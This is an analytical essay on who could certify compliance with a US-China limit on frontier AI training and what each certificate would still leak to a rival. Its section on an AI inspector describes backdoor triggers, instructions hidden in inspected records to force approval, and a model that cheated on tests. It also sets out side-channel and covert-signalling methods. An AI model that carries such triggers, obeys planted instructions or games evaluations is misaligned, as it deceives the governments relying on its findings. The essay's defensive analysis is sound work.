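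A finding that a state is innocent can be unwelcome. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. A certifier can do its job well and still fail to prevent an attack if the state relying on it has not committed to accept its findings.

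Governments can also punish inspectors. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, early in his second term. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled his dismissal unlawful.

The ratings below are judgments, since most of these arrangements have never existed for AI.

| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Access | Secrecy | Unwelcome findings | Acceptance by both |
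|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New international agency | Good on paper | Has to hire it | Strong, if the treaty grants it | Fair | None yet, though older agencies have a record | Possible but slow |
| US-Chinese secretariat | Balanced rather than independent | Good | Good | Weak against the rival's own staff | Deadlock likely | Best chance |
| Neutral state | Fair | Limited | Depends on the agreement | Fair | Exposed to pressure | Possible |
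| National AI institutes | Poor | Good | Good at home only | Good at home | Some have a record | Unlikely |
| Private auditors | Fair | Good | Depends on the companies | Fair | Some have a record | Unlikely |
| AI system that is then wiped | Depends on who trained it | Unproven | Whatever the parties feed it | Good if the wiping works | None | Unknown |

### Do past treaties favor a third party?

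In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre analyzed 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They asked whether the treaty's members inspected each other, created a new organization to do it, or gave the job to an existing one.

Bilateral treaties used mutual inspection 95 percent of the time and institutional inspectors only 4.9 percent, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. If these percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, the only whole numbers that fit have institutional inspectors in 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones.

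Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as a strong precedent for using institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. They say large treaties use such inspectors because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The coordination problem disappears when there are only two states. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and so 18,528 possible pairs of inspector and host, counting each pair once, while a treaty between the United States and China would have one. The argument about political motives still applies, but few pairs of rivals found it persuasive in the past. Taken at face value, the figures are evidence against using a third party between two states.

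However, the figures come from a database of treaties, so they leave out deals that states rejected. Coe and Vaynman found that governments rejected some deals because inspection would have revealed too much. The mutual inspections that rivals did accept could also be fairly narrow. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Checking a limit on training runs is more intrusive, because the inspector has to learn what happens inside the building.

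So the data suggest that rivals prefer to do their own inspections when inspecting gives away little, but don't show what rivals would do when it gives away a lot. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent decisions, because each treaty contains three on average.

Among the agreements studied, all 10 clauses that protected satellites and other national monitoring from interference were in bilateral treaties, as were all 7 bans on concealment. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. An agreement between two AI powers could combine these practices by letting each state watch the other's buildings from space and having a third party remotely monitor the equipment inside.

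### A new international agency

For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organization modeled on the OPCW, which has long experience with private industry. Its main tool would be a monitoring network like the 337-facility one that detects nuclear tests. The AI version would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with reports that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the biggest sites routinely, and any site when something looked odd or a member asked.

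The network would also trigger some inspections automatically, so nobody would have to make an accusation. This is an advantage over most of the alternatives, because governments have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a great power as its patron. But a state worried about sabotage would object to the network itself, since power-grid data are among the details it most wants to hide.

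Scher and colleagues fear that an AI race could cause human extinction, so the coalition they propose would stop dangerous work as well as carry out verification. A state that only wanted to calm its rival would need much less.

Staffing would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, or about 4 to 38 times as much. The OPCW also already loses experienced staff because it makes them leave after seven years.

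An agency could afford to pay inspectors more. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $100 million a year at $1 million each. The same money would buy about 3,200 H100 chips at 2025 prices, or 0.3 percent of the million-chip fleet in the earlier examples. Loyalty is the harder problem, since inspectors who came from an AI company and expect to return to one have a reason not to offend it. The agency could, at added cost, ban them from working for an inspected company for several years after they leave and pay them during that time.

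A new agency would also take time to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the convention's procedures have largely lasted because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. An AI agency that took four years to open would start work with procedures designed for outdated machines.

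### A joint secretariat or a neutral state

The jointly governed secretariat proposed in War on the Rocks could start sooner than a treaty organization with many members, and both governments would control its rules.

Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, after years of nuclear rivalry. Each country's inspectors still inspect the other's plants. The arrangement has worked for 35 years, which shows that former rivals can run an inspectorate together. But both countries had civilian presidents who wanted to end the rivalry, and both invited the IAEA to inspect as well.

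The staff of a US-Chinese secretariat would include the people each state feared, a problem that Argentina and Brazil hardly faced. The secretariat would need some way to use staff from both countries without letting either group see everything.

A neutral state avoids this problem. It would have its own inspectors and its own laws against spying, and neither rival would fear an attack from it. The United States and China have tried such an arrangement. The 1953 Korean armistice, which Chinese and American commanders signed, created a commission of four neutral countries to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new weapons. The US-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Koreans and Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

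Each side had picked neutrals it expected to be friendly, so the commission often split two against two, along the same lines as the dispute it was supposed to settle. The UN Command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstructing inspections in the North, and in 1956 it made the inspection teams leave the South. The following year it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the armistice's limits on new weapons.

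Deadlock would be less likely if the two rivals jointly chose one neutral country as the certifier. Singapore is an obvious candidate because its AI safety institute has already tested a secret Google model in an enclave. But Singapore is a small country that buys its chips from one rival and trades heavily with the other, so it would be under enormous pressure if it had to announce that either had crossed the threshold. It would be better suited to hosting the certifier's offices, or to being one of several members, than to judging alone.

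### National institutes and private auditors

National AI institutes are well ahead of other candidates in skill. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. Some institutes also publish awkward results. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) recounts that on 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

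Dong Ting, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains why China would not accept American evaluators. American institutions write most of the standards, American companies make the products, and outsiders often cannot tell who did the assessment. Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that help justify export controls. To Beijing, such a system looks inseparable from the interests of American companies. Dong also writes that a safety pledge without external checks would do little to reassure Washington, however sincere it was.

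Proposals for domestic oversight in the United States would deepen Beijing's suspicion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that accredited private firms help examine AI developers while the federal government makes every binding decision. That makes sense for domestic law, because private firms should not punish their own clients, but an international certifier that answered to the same government would not be independent.

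Capacity is a problem even for domestic testing bodies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require pre-release testing by CAISI, the American government's AI testing center. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. A late inspection should instead mean no certificate, because otherwise a state could pass by delaying the inspectors.

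Private auditors can be more independent of governments. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the strength of its evidence, which is the kind of record a certifier needs. But METR's access still depends on the consent of the companies it examines.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It gives outside auditors a more official role. According to the Associated Press, the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor under the accord could help Americans judge American companies, but Beijing would see a firm working under an agreement between those companies and the president of a rival state. The accord could still help a later agreement if the auditors develop and publish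 common methods for examining secret records.

### An AI inspector that forgets

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested using AI systems as inspectors. The attraction is that technicians can erase an AI system and everything it has read. A human inspector who has studied a data center's power supply can't forget it on command, and may later talk, take a bribe or change employers.

The sealed room with three computer clusters, which Cankaya designed for rerunning AI work, could house such an inspector.

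1. Both states agree on the AI model, its instructions and a list of permitted answers, such as "below the limit", "not below the limit" and "can't tell".
2. Each state checks the fingerprint of the model's weights as technicians load them.
3. The model reads the state's records, reruns samples of past work and asks for more evidence where it finds gaps.
4. A simple program confirms that the answer is on the list and releases it.
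5. Technicians from both states cut the power and check that the memory is empty.

An AI inspector could read millions of records in the time a human team needs to read a few hundred, and it would not need a $1 million salary. But whoever trained the model could have taught it to approve any file that contains a secret phrase, and researchers have no reliable way to find every such trigger. The inspected state also writes most of the records the model reads, and could hide instructions in them telling it to approve. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, which suggests that a capable model might take shortcuts in an inspection too.

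Each state could supply its own model, and the room would release an answer only if the models agreed. Suppose each model wrongly clears 10 percent of violators. If their errors were independent, both models would clear only 1 percent of violators. If they shared a weakness because their makers had trained them on similar text, the figure could be close to 10 percent. Rival laboratories using similar methods may well produce models with the same blind spots.

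Wiping the model's memory also makes an appeal harder, because nobody can ask the model why it refused a certificate. The parties could solve this by repeating the inspection exactly while a human panel watches. This would require the state's records, which the state already stores under a commitment, and the model's weights and the random numbers it used, which both sides would have to keep.

A government is unlikely to base a decision about going to war on the findings of an AI inspector that no longer exists. For now, an AI inspector looks most useful for sorting records and picking out the few that people should examine.

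### How much trust each method needs

The choice of certifier also depends on how the certifier gets its evidence. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of 12 Chinese and Western researchers. The paper examines how governments can turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. It divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary.

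On a natural reading of those names, each approach places trust in different people.

| Approach | Typical methods | Whom the relying state has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Site visits, interviews, audits of records | The inspectors |
| Proof-based | Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Whoever confirms that the proofs cover all the work |
| Infrastructure-based | Attesting chips, network taps, power meters | The makers of the equipment and those who check it for tampering |

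Oversight requires the most trust in the certifier, because the inspectors see the secrets and the relying state has only their word. With a mathematical proof, the relying state can check the result on its own computers, so it needs a certifier only to make sure that no chips were left out. That certifier could be a much less trusted body than one that inspects sites. But proofs of training are the least developed of these methods, so an early certificate would have to rely on oversight.

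Shih and colleagues also call for research on verification tools that both sides can trust. A state will suspect any tool that its rival built alone. Funding could become an obstacle. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. If only the US government paid for the tools, Chinese engineers would need to examine every part before Beijing relied on them.

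### Dividing the job so that nobody has to be trusted alone

No candidate in the table is good at everything, so the states could divide the work among several. They could use cryptography to prevent any of them from reading the evidence or signing the certificate alone.

Suppose the number 7 is the key that unlocks a state's records. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the American member the point (1, 10), the Chinese member (2, 13) and a third party (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone fits a line through any starting value, so a single member learns nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a point gives nothing away.)

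Members can also add up numbers that none of them is allowed to see. Suppose one site has 40,000 unexplained chip-hours and another has 35,000. Working in thousands, the first site splits its figure into 12, 61 and −33, and the second into −20, 8 and 47. Each member gets one piece from each site and adds the two, which gives −8, 69 and 14. Those sums add up to the correct total of 75, but no member has learned either site's figure. With more computation, the members can reveal whether the total is under the limit without revealing the total itself.

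Signing can work in a similar way. Each member holds a share of the signing key, and the group can produce a valid signature only if enough members use their shares. The states have to decide how many is enough.

With three members and two signatures required, the neutral member decides whenever the rivals disagree. They will disagree in every case that matters, so this design brings back the single trusted body it was meant to replace. More neutral members would help. Suppose a state that wants to corrupt the result has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each neutral member. The inspected state might want a false pass, and the relying state might want to block a true one to excuse an attack.

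| Members besides the two rivals | Signatures needed | Chance that a cheating inspected state gets a false pass | Chance that a hostile relying state blocks a true pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 of 3 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Three | 3 of 5 | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Three | 4 of 5 | 0.1 percent | 27 percent |

The 3 of 5 rule gives both dangers equal weight. A relying state would probably insist on 4 of 5, since it fears a false pass most, and the inspected state would resist. Independence is again the weak assumption, because an intelligence service that can infiltrate one small country's delegation can probably infiltrate two.

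The members could also sign separately instead of jointly, so everyone would see who had refused. If the relying state's member refused a certificate that all three neutrals had signed, other governments would have reason to doubt the refusal, and an attack would be harder to justify.

Opening the evidence needs a stricter rule than signing the certificate. If any two of the three members could open the records, the relying state could read them with the third party's help. The agreement should therefore require every member's consent, including that of the inspected state's member. The inspected state could refuse, but a refusal would count as a failed audit, as being unable to produce the data behind a hash does in Cankaya's design.

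The certifier could also divide the work between two teams. One would count chips and read meters at the sites without seeing any computing records. The other would examine the records in the sealed room, where code numbers replace the names of the sites. A spy would need to be on both teams to learn which building held the most important work. But each team would miss problems that show up only when their evidence is compared, such as a site whose power use doesn't fit its records. A small group with access to both sets of evidence would have to handle those cases, and it would become the obvious target for recruitment.

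However the states divide the work, someone still has to go to the data center and check that the meter is connected to the right cable.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The US and Chinese governments would both have to agree on any certifier, and they have barely begun to talk about AI safety. They discussed a formal AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but did not finalize it. On 20 September, after meeting He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the next round would be in November.

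It is unclear whether officials held that round. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Neither side's public account of the leaders' meeting mentions verification. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

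Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least some minimal limits on AI would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 20 November he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", again without details (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*). If the guardrails ever include a measurable limit, somebody will have to check whether both countries comply.

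Abiri argues that the planned channel for AI incidents is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Several Chinese researchers also see room for progress. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that the channel requires the two sides to recognize shared weaknesses, but not to establish strategic trust first. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

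Dong goes furthest in supporting verification. Dong thinks cooperation can begin before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control, and wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to work out together what to test, what evidence to require, and how to check it without exposing a model's weights. Dong rejects a one-off certificate and asks for verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed". A certificate issued by a mixed international body and renewed every few weeks would meet most of that demand.

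American specialists are more doubtful. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, on whether arms control is a suitable framework at this stage: "The short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

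Lewis's point about data is a reason to start with a smaller step than creating a certifier. At the same Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognize a test. American and Chinese evaluators could each test the same openly available model, which contains no secrets, and compare their results. If they could not agree on what that model can do, no certifier could settle what a secret model can do.

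## What would still leak?

Even if Washington and Beijing accepted the same certifier and all its equipment worked, the rival would still learn something from every certificate, because a certificate with no new information could not reassure it. A saboteur might be able to use that information, and more could leak along with it. There are six possible sources of leaks.

| Source of the leak | What a saboteur could gain | What reduces the leak | Can cryptography close it? |
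|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate itself | How close the program is, and anything hidden in the signature | Fixed wording and only one valid signature | Hidden messages yes, the answer no |
| Repeated certificates | The program's pace, and so a date to strike before | Fewer answers, on fixed dates | No |
| Inspectors' memories | Backup power, guard routines, research ideas | Narrow access and mixed teams | No |
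| Monitoring equipment | When and where training is running | Slower sensors, shielding, one-way links | Only for the data, not for physical signals |
| The certifier's files | The full inventory and activity records | Keeping only fingerprints, wiping the rest | Mostly |
| Combination with outside data | Which of the visible sites matters most | Longer reporting periods, smoother power use | No |

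### Working out when to strike

Take certificates with three bands: below 10 percent of the threshold, 10 to 50 percent, and above 50 percent. Suppose a program enters the middle band and leaves it eight months later. Its largest training run has grown fivefold in eight months, which is 5^(12/8), or about 11 times a year. It now has to double once more to reach the threshold, and at the same pace that will take

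8 × ln(2) / ln(5) ≈ 3.4 months

Although every certificate was true and none included growth figures, a rival that needed two months to prepare an attack would know from them that it had about six weeks to decide.

The estimate would be rougher in practice. With monthly certificates, each change of band could have happened at any time in the previous month, so the rival could say only that the threshold was 2.0 to 3.9 months away. A state's largest run also grows in jumps, so a program might stay at 60 percent for half a year and then pass the threshold in one step. Even so, a frightened government might act on the estimate.

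The same arithmetic can also prevent an attack. If the program had taken 30 months to cross the middle band, its compute would be growing only 1.9 times a year and the threshold would be about 13 months away, so the rival would have time to wait. The inspected state therefore can't remove the timing information without also removing much of the reassurance, though it can still withhold information about where and how to attack.

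The next table applies several remedies to the fast-growing program, assuming its pace stays constant. The middle column gives the rival's estimate on the day it learns that the program has left the middle band.

| Design | Rival's estimate of the time left | What the relying state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bands divided at 10 and 50 percent, monthly | 2.0 to 3.9 months | Nothing (the starting point) |
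| Wider middle band, 2 to 50 percent | 2.2 to 3.7 months | Detail, since the middle band now covers programs 3 to 19 months away |
| Wider middle band, 10 to 90 percent | Less than 3 weeks | Almost all the warning |
| Original bands, quarterly, with the changes reported nine months apart | 0 to 5.2 months | Up to three months without news |
| Original bands, monthly, but three months late | 0 to 4 weeks | Almost all the warning |
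| A single yes or no at the threshold | None | All warning before the threshold |

Lowering the bottom of the middle band makes the rival's estimate slightly more precise, because the rival can measure growth over a longer period. A known delay doesn't hide the pace either, because the rival can subtract it. Both delay and a higher top band protect the program only by leaving the rival too little time to respond, and a rival that expected this might attack earlier as a precaution.

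A single yes-or-no answer on whether the program has crossed a line well below the threshold seems the best compromise. If the line were at 10 percent, the program in the example would still be about 11 months from the threshold when the answer changed. The rival could not calculate the pace from one change, and the two governments would have time to talk. But after that change, the relying state would get no further reassurance until the governments agreed on a second line, and crossing that line would reveal the pace.

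### Late, refused and withdrawn certificates

The rival also learns something when a certificate fails to arrive. Suppose it believes, as in the earlier example, that there is a 7 percent chance of a secret violation. If honest states are late 5 percent of the time and violators are late half the time, one late certificate raises its suspicion to

(0.07 × 0.5) / (0.07 × 0.5 + 0.93 × 0.05) ≈ 43 percent

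These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a late certificate becomes more alarming as honest states more reliably deliver theirs on time.

A saboteur could also use a late certificate to find out whether an attack had worked. If they secretly damaged a cooling plant and the next certificate was late because a site's records were incomplete, they would know that the damage had stopped the site. Similarly, War on the Rocks warns that patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. If the certifier withdrew a certificate a few days after satellite images showed inspectors arriving at a data center, a rival could guess that they had found the problem there.

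Fixed reporting dates would help with all of this. The certifier would publish on the same day each month, hold ordinary bad news until then, and never explain a gap. It could also leave some certificates blank at random. If it did this to a tenth of them, a missing answer in the example would raise suspicion to 22 percent instead of 43 percent. The certifier could commit to the list of blank months in advance and open the commitment years later, to show that it had not made up the list afterward.

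The relying state would lose a tenth of its certificates this way. It would also wait longer for bad news, which could be serious when the threshold is three months away. An agreement would need an exception for urgent findings, but any use of the exception would reveal that there was an urgent finding.

### A message hidden in the signature

Even a one-word certificate could contain a secret message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts how this problem was discovered. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union check how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could verify but the Americans could not forge.

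ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes how trucks would have moved 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying a dummy load. A sealed unit in each silo would have detected whether a missile was present, and a Soviet-built module would have authenticated the unit's report. Gustavus Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that the module's output could contain hidden information about the missiles' locations. The National Security Agency accepted the theory but thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice.

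The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributes to its cost. Some of the background is doubtful. A ScienceBlogs reader objected that the treaty in the story did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles, and the plan may have concerned the later MX missile instead.

Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has a huge number of valid signatures. A machine rigged to leak can keep drawing random numbers until the last ten binary digits of the signature match the code it is meant to send. That takes about 1,000 tries on average, which a computer can finish almost instantly. Ten digits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos. Simmons writes in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

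The amount of hidden information matters because honest certificates contain so little. If a program moved up a band twice in five years of monthly certificates, the certificates would reveal only the dates of those two changes, about 11 bits. A location on the worldwide grid described earlier takes 28 bits. A machine that hid ten bits in each signature could send the location of a secret data center in three months. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature methods could conceal a couple of hundred bits, enough for seven locations in one certificate.

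Signature methods that allow only one valid signature for each message and key can close this leak, because the machine then has no choice of signature in which to hide information. The certificate's wording, date format and serial number should also follow fixed rules, since the machine could encode information in any detail it was free to vary.

### Signals from the monitoring equipment

Sensors can leak much more than signatures. The sealed power meter proposed earlier could reveal what a data center is doing. In a large training run, the chips alternate between heavy computing and lower-power communication about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes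 of whole-facility power readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

That would be very useful to a certifier and just as useful to a saboteur who could read the meter. The saboteur would learn which building was training a model, and could tell that an attack had succeeded if the rhythm in the readings stopped.

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that released only daily totals would hide the rhythm completely. It might still show when a run began and ended, because *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large, fairly steady load that can last from several days to several months. Monthly totals would hide most of that timing too, but would still be enough for a rough check on total computing. If the certifier also wanted to detect hidden training, it could run the detection method inside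 an information barrier and release only a yes or no.

A spy at the electricity company might see the same rhythm without touching the certifier's meter. The inspected state could disguise it by varying the work in each training step, but in small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective version required 93 to 267 percent more compute. It would also look like an attempt to deceive the certifier. A better solution would be to smooth the site's demand with batteries and put the certifier's meter between the batteries and the chips, so that the electricity company would see only the smoothed signal while the certifier would still see the real one.

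Sensors closer to the chips pick up more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a network's design and weights. A probe that a rival installed only to identify the type of work might therefore also pick up signals that reveal the model's design or weights.

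One remedy is to record only what is needed to answer the question. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their results changed little when they kept only one reading in 256. The parties could agree on a probe that physically cannot record faster than this lower rate, although nobody has shown that the slower recording reveals no other secrets.

Network taps have a similar problem, because checking their hashes cannot reveal a message hidden in the signal's timing, its analog properties or the headers of network packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that erases messages hidden in any of these places. Rival states would probably want a gateway with its rules fixed in the circuitry, but Cankaya notes that nobody has built one yet.

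### Jammers, metal boxes and one-way links

Equipment can also send data without a cable. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), researchers have sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15 cm concrete wall using radio emissions from ordinary computer memory. Others have sent 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel using ultrasound.

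The proposed defense combines metal enclosures, filters on power lines, jammers, listening sensors and surprise inspections. Some of the measures are simple. Letting cooling water fall through open air interrupts sound traveling along it, and a tempered glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel. The principle comes from a formula for the most data a channel can carry:

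bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Enclosures weaken the signal and jammers raise the noise. To limit a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the defenders have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, at most about 0.5 percent of the racks' price. The estimate excludes guards and inspections and comes from a three-week study, not a tested prototype.

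The defenses are meant to stop a data center's owner from smuggling information past the certifier, so they allow the few thousand bits a second discussed earlier. That limit is far too high to prevent leaks to a rival. A rival's device in the sealed room would need only one bit to report that this building held the most important training run, and perhaps a few dozen to send the exact total that the certificate gives only as a band.

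Cankaya therefore sees practically no chance of leaks to the relying state. The sealed room could be as small as three racks, so the state could afford to shield it much more strongly and guard it more closely than a whole data center. But a separate room at every site would mean many places where something could go wrong. A single shared room would be easier to guard, but secret data would have to leave the sites to reach it.

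Another defense is the data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes data centers that use diodes, strict separation between systems and mathematically checked communication rules to protect AI models from the most capable governments. RAND says these centers could be built today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them impractical for general use.

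The design would help an inspected state protect a finished model, but RAND wrote it for running trained models, not for training new ones. A diode also controls only which way data flows, not how much. The certifier can send questions in through one diode, but the answers must come out through another, and a fast outgoing link could carry an entire database. The safest output would be something like a lamp that shows green or red, as on the plutonium measuring equipment, and changes only on the reporting date.

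### What people remember and what files keep

An inspector could still leak facts short enough to remember, such as the coordinates of a hidden site or the fact that the backup generators share one fuel line. No inspector could memorize the terabytes of numbers in a frontier model. But RAND warns, in a separate report on protecting research ideas, that algorithmic insights can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen.

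Cankaya suggests that the inspected state could require inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. That would make it harder to plant a device or photograph a document, but it wouldn't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw. The state can do more by controlling what inspectors see, for instance with the plain sealed room described earlier. It could also insist that the same few people always visit a given site. Fewer people would then know each site's weaknesses, although a foreign agency would have longer to recruit one of them.

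The certifier's files are more dangerous than any one person's memory because they cover every site and would last. War on the Rocks argues that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data both now and with future AI systems. A better AI system in 2030 might infer how a laboratory organizes its experiments from a log that looks meaningless in 2026. That would be less useful for sabotage if the laboratory had changed by then, but substations and buildings change slowly.

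The best protection is for the certifier never to hold the data. In Cankaya's system, the certifier stores only hashes. Their arrival times could still show how busy each group of chips was, and a gap could show an outage. The state could send dummy traffic over idle cables to keep the hashes arriving at a constant rate.

Some evidence will still pass through the certifier's computers, and the inspected state will want to know that it has been erased. Cankaya describes a test for this, intended for the state's own machines. The tester fills a computer's memory with random data, then requires the computer to return randomly chosen pieces too quickly to fetch them from elsewhere. If it returns the correct data in time, it has no space left for anything else. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The state could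 use the same test on the certifier's equipment, but the test would not detect a copy that someone had already moved to another device.

### Combining the certificate with everything else

A rival would combine each certificate with its own intelligence. As a hypothetical example, suppose it has photographs of 40 large data centers and learns on 1 March that the program has moved up a band, which means a training run passed the line in February. If heat images and electricity data show that only four of the sites ran near full power throughout the preceding weeks, the rival has cut its list of likely targets from 40 to 4, even though the certificate named no site. Quarterly certificates would make this harder, because more sites would fit a three-month period.

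Supply chains offer further clues. According to a report quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, longer waits for Chinese-made generators and transformers would be a sign that China was diverting them to its own data centers. Efforts to protect supply chains can also create new secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers. Such a map would help find weak points before an enemy did, but a saboteur who obtained it could use it to find the same weak points.

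An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks mainly argues that software better at spotting a forbidden training run in compliance data is also better at drawing other conclusions from that data. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring, publications and shipments, even a narrow report could show when a new model was due or how fast a country could mobilize its computing. If the parties restrict the data to prevent this, they will be less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

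This is a good reason to expect an agreement to need renegotiation as AI improves, but a weaker reason to reject certificates altogether, because a rival can already analyze satellite images and job advertisements. A certificate should be judged by how much more it would let the rival infer. A few yes-or-no answers a year would probably add little, while a live feed of hashes or meter readings could add a lot.

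The article's answer is filterability, meaning that the monitoring system has to separate the compliance answer from everything else it could pick up, and let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers have at least a partial method for each of those checks. The state can compare the taps' hashes with its own copy of the traffic, test whether a computer has wiped its memory, and watch the outgoing link through a splitter. As War on the Rocks concedes, whether all this would hold against a determined government is still conjecture.

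Even perfect filterability would cover only the agreed monitoring channels. The inspected state could verify that only a single yes or no had left the building, but not what the rival inferred by combining that answer with its own photographs.

Better cryptography has the same limit. A zero-knowledge proof would hide the records, though usually not the model's architecture. Cankaya describes a newer method that hides the architecture of some image-recognition networks but still reveals their approximate size. Even if a later version hid the size too, the rival would still receive the answer and the date. In the three-band example, those would be enough for the rival to work out that it had about 3.4 months.
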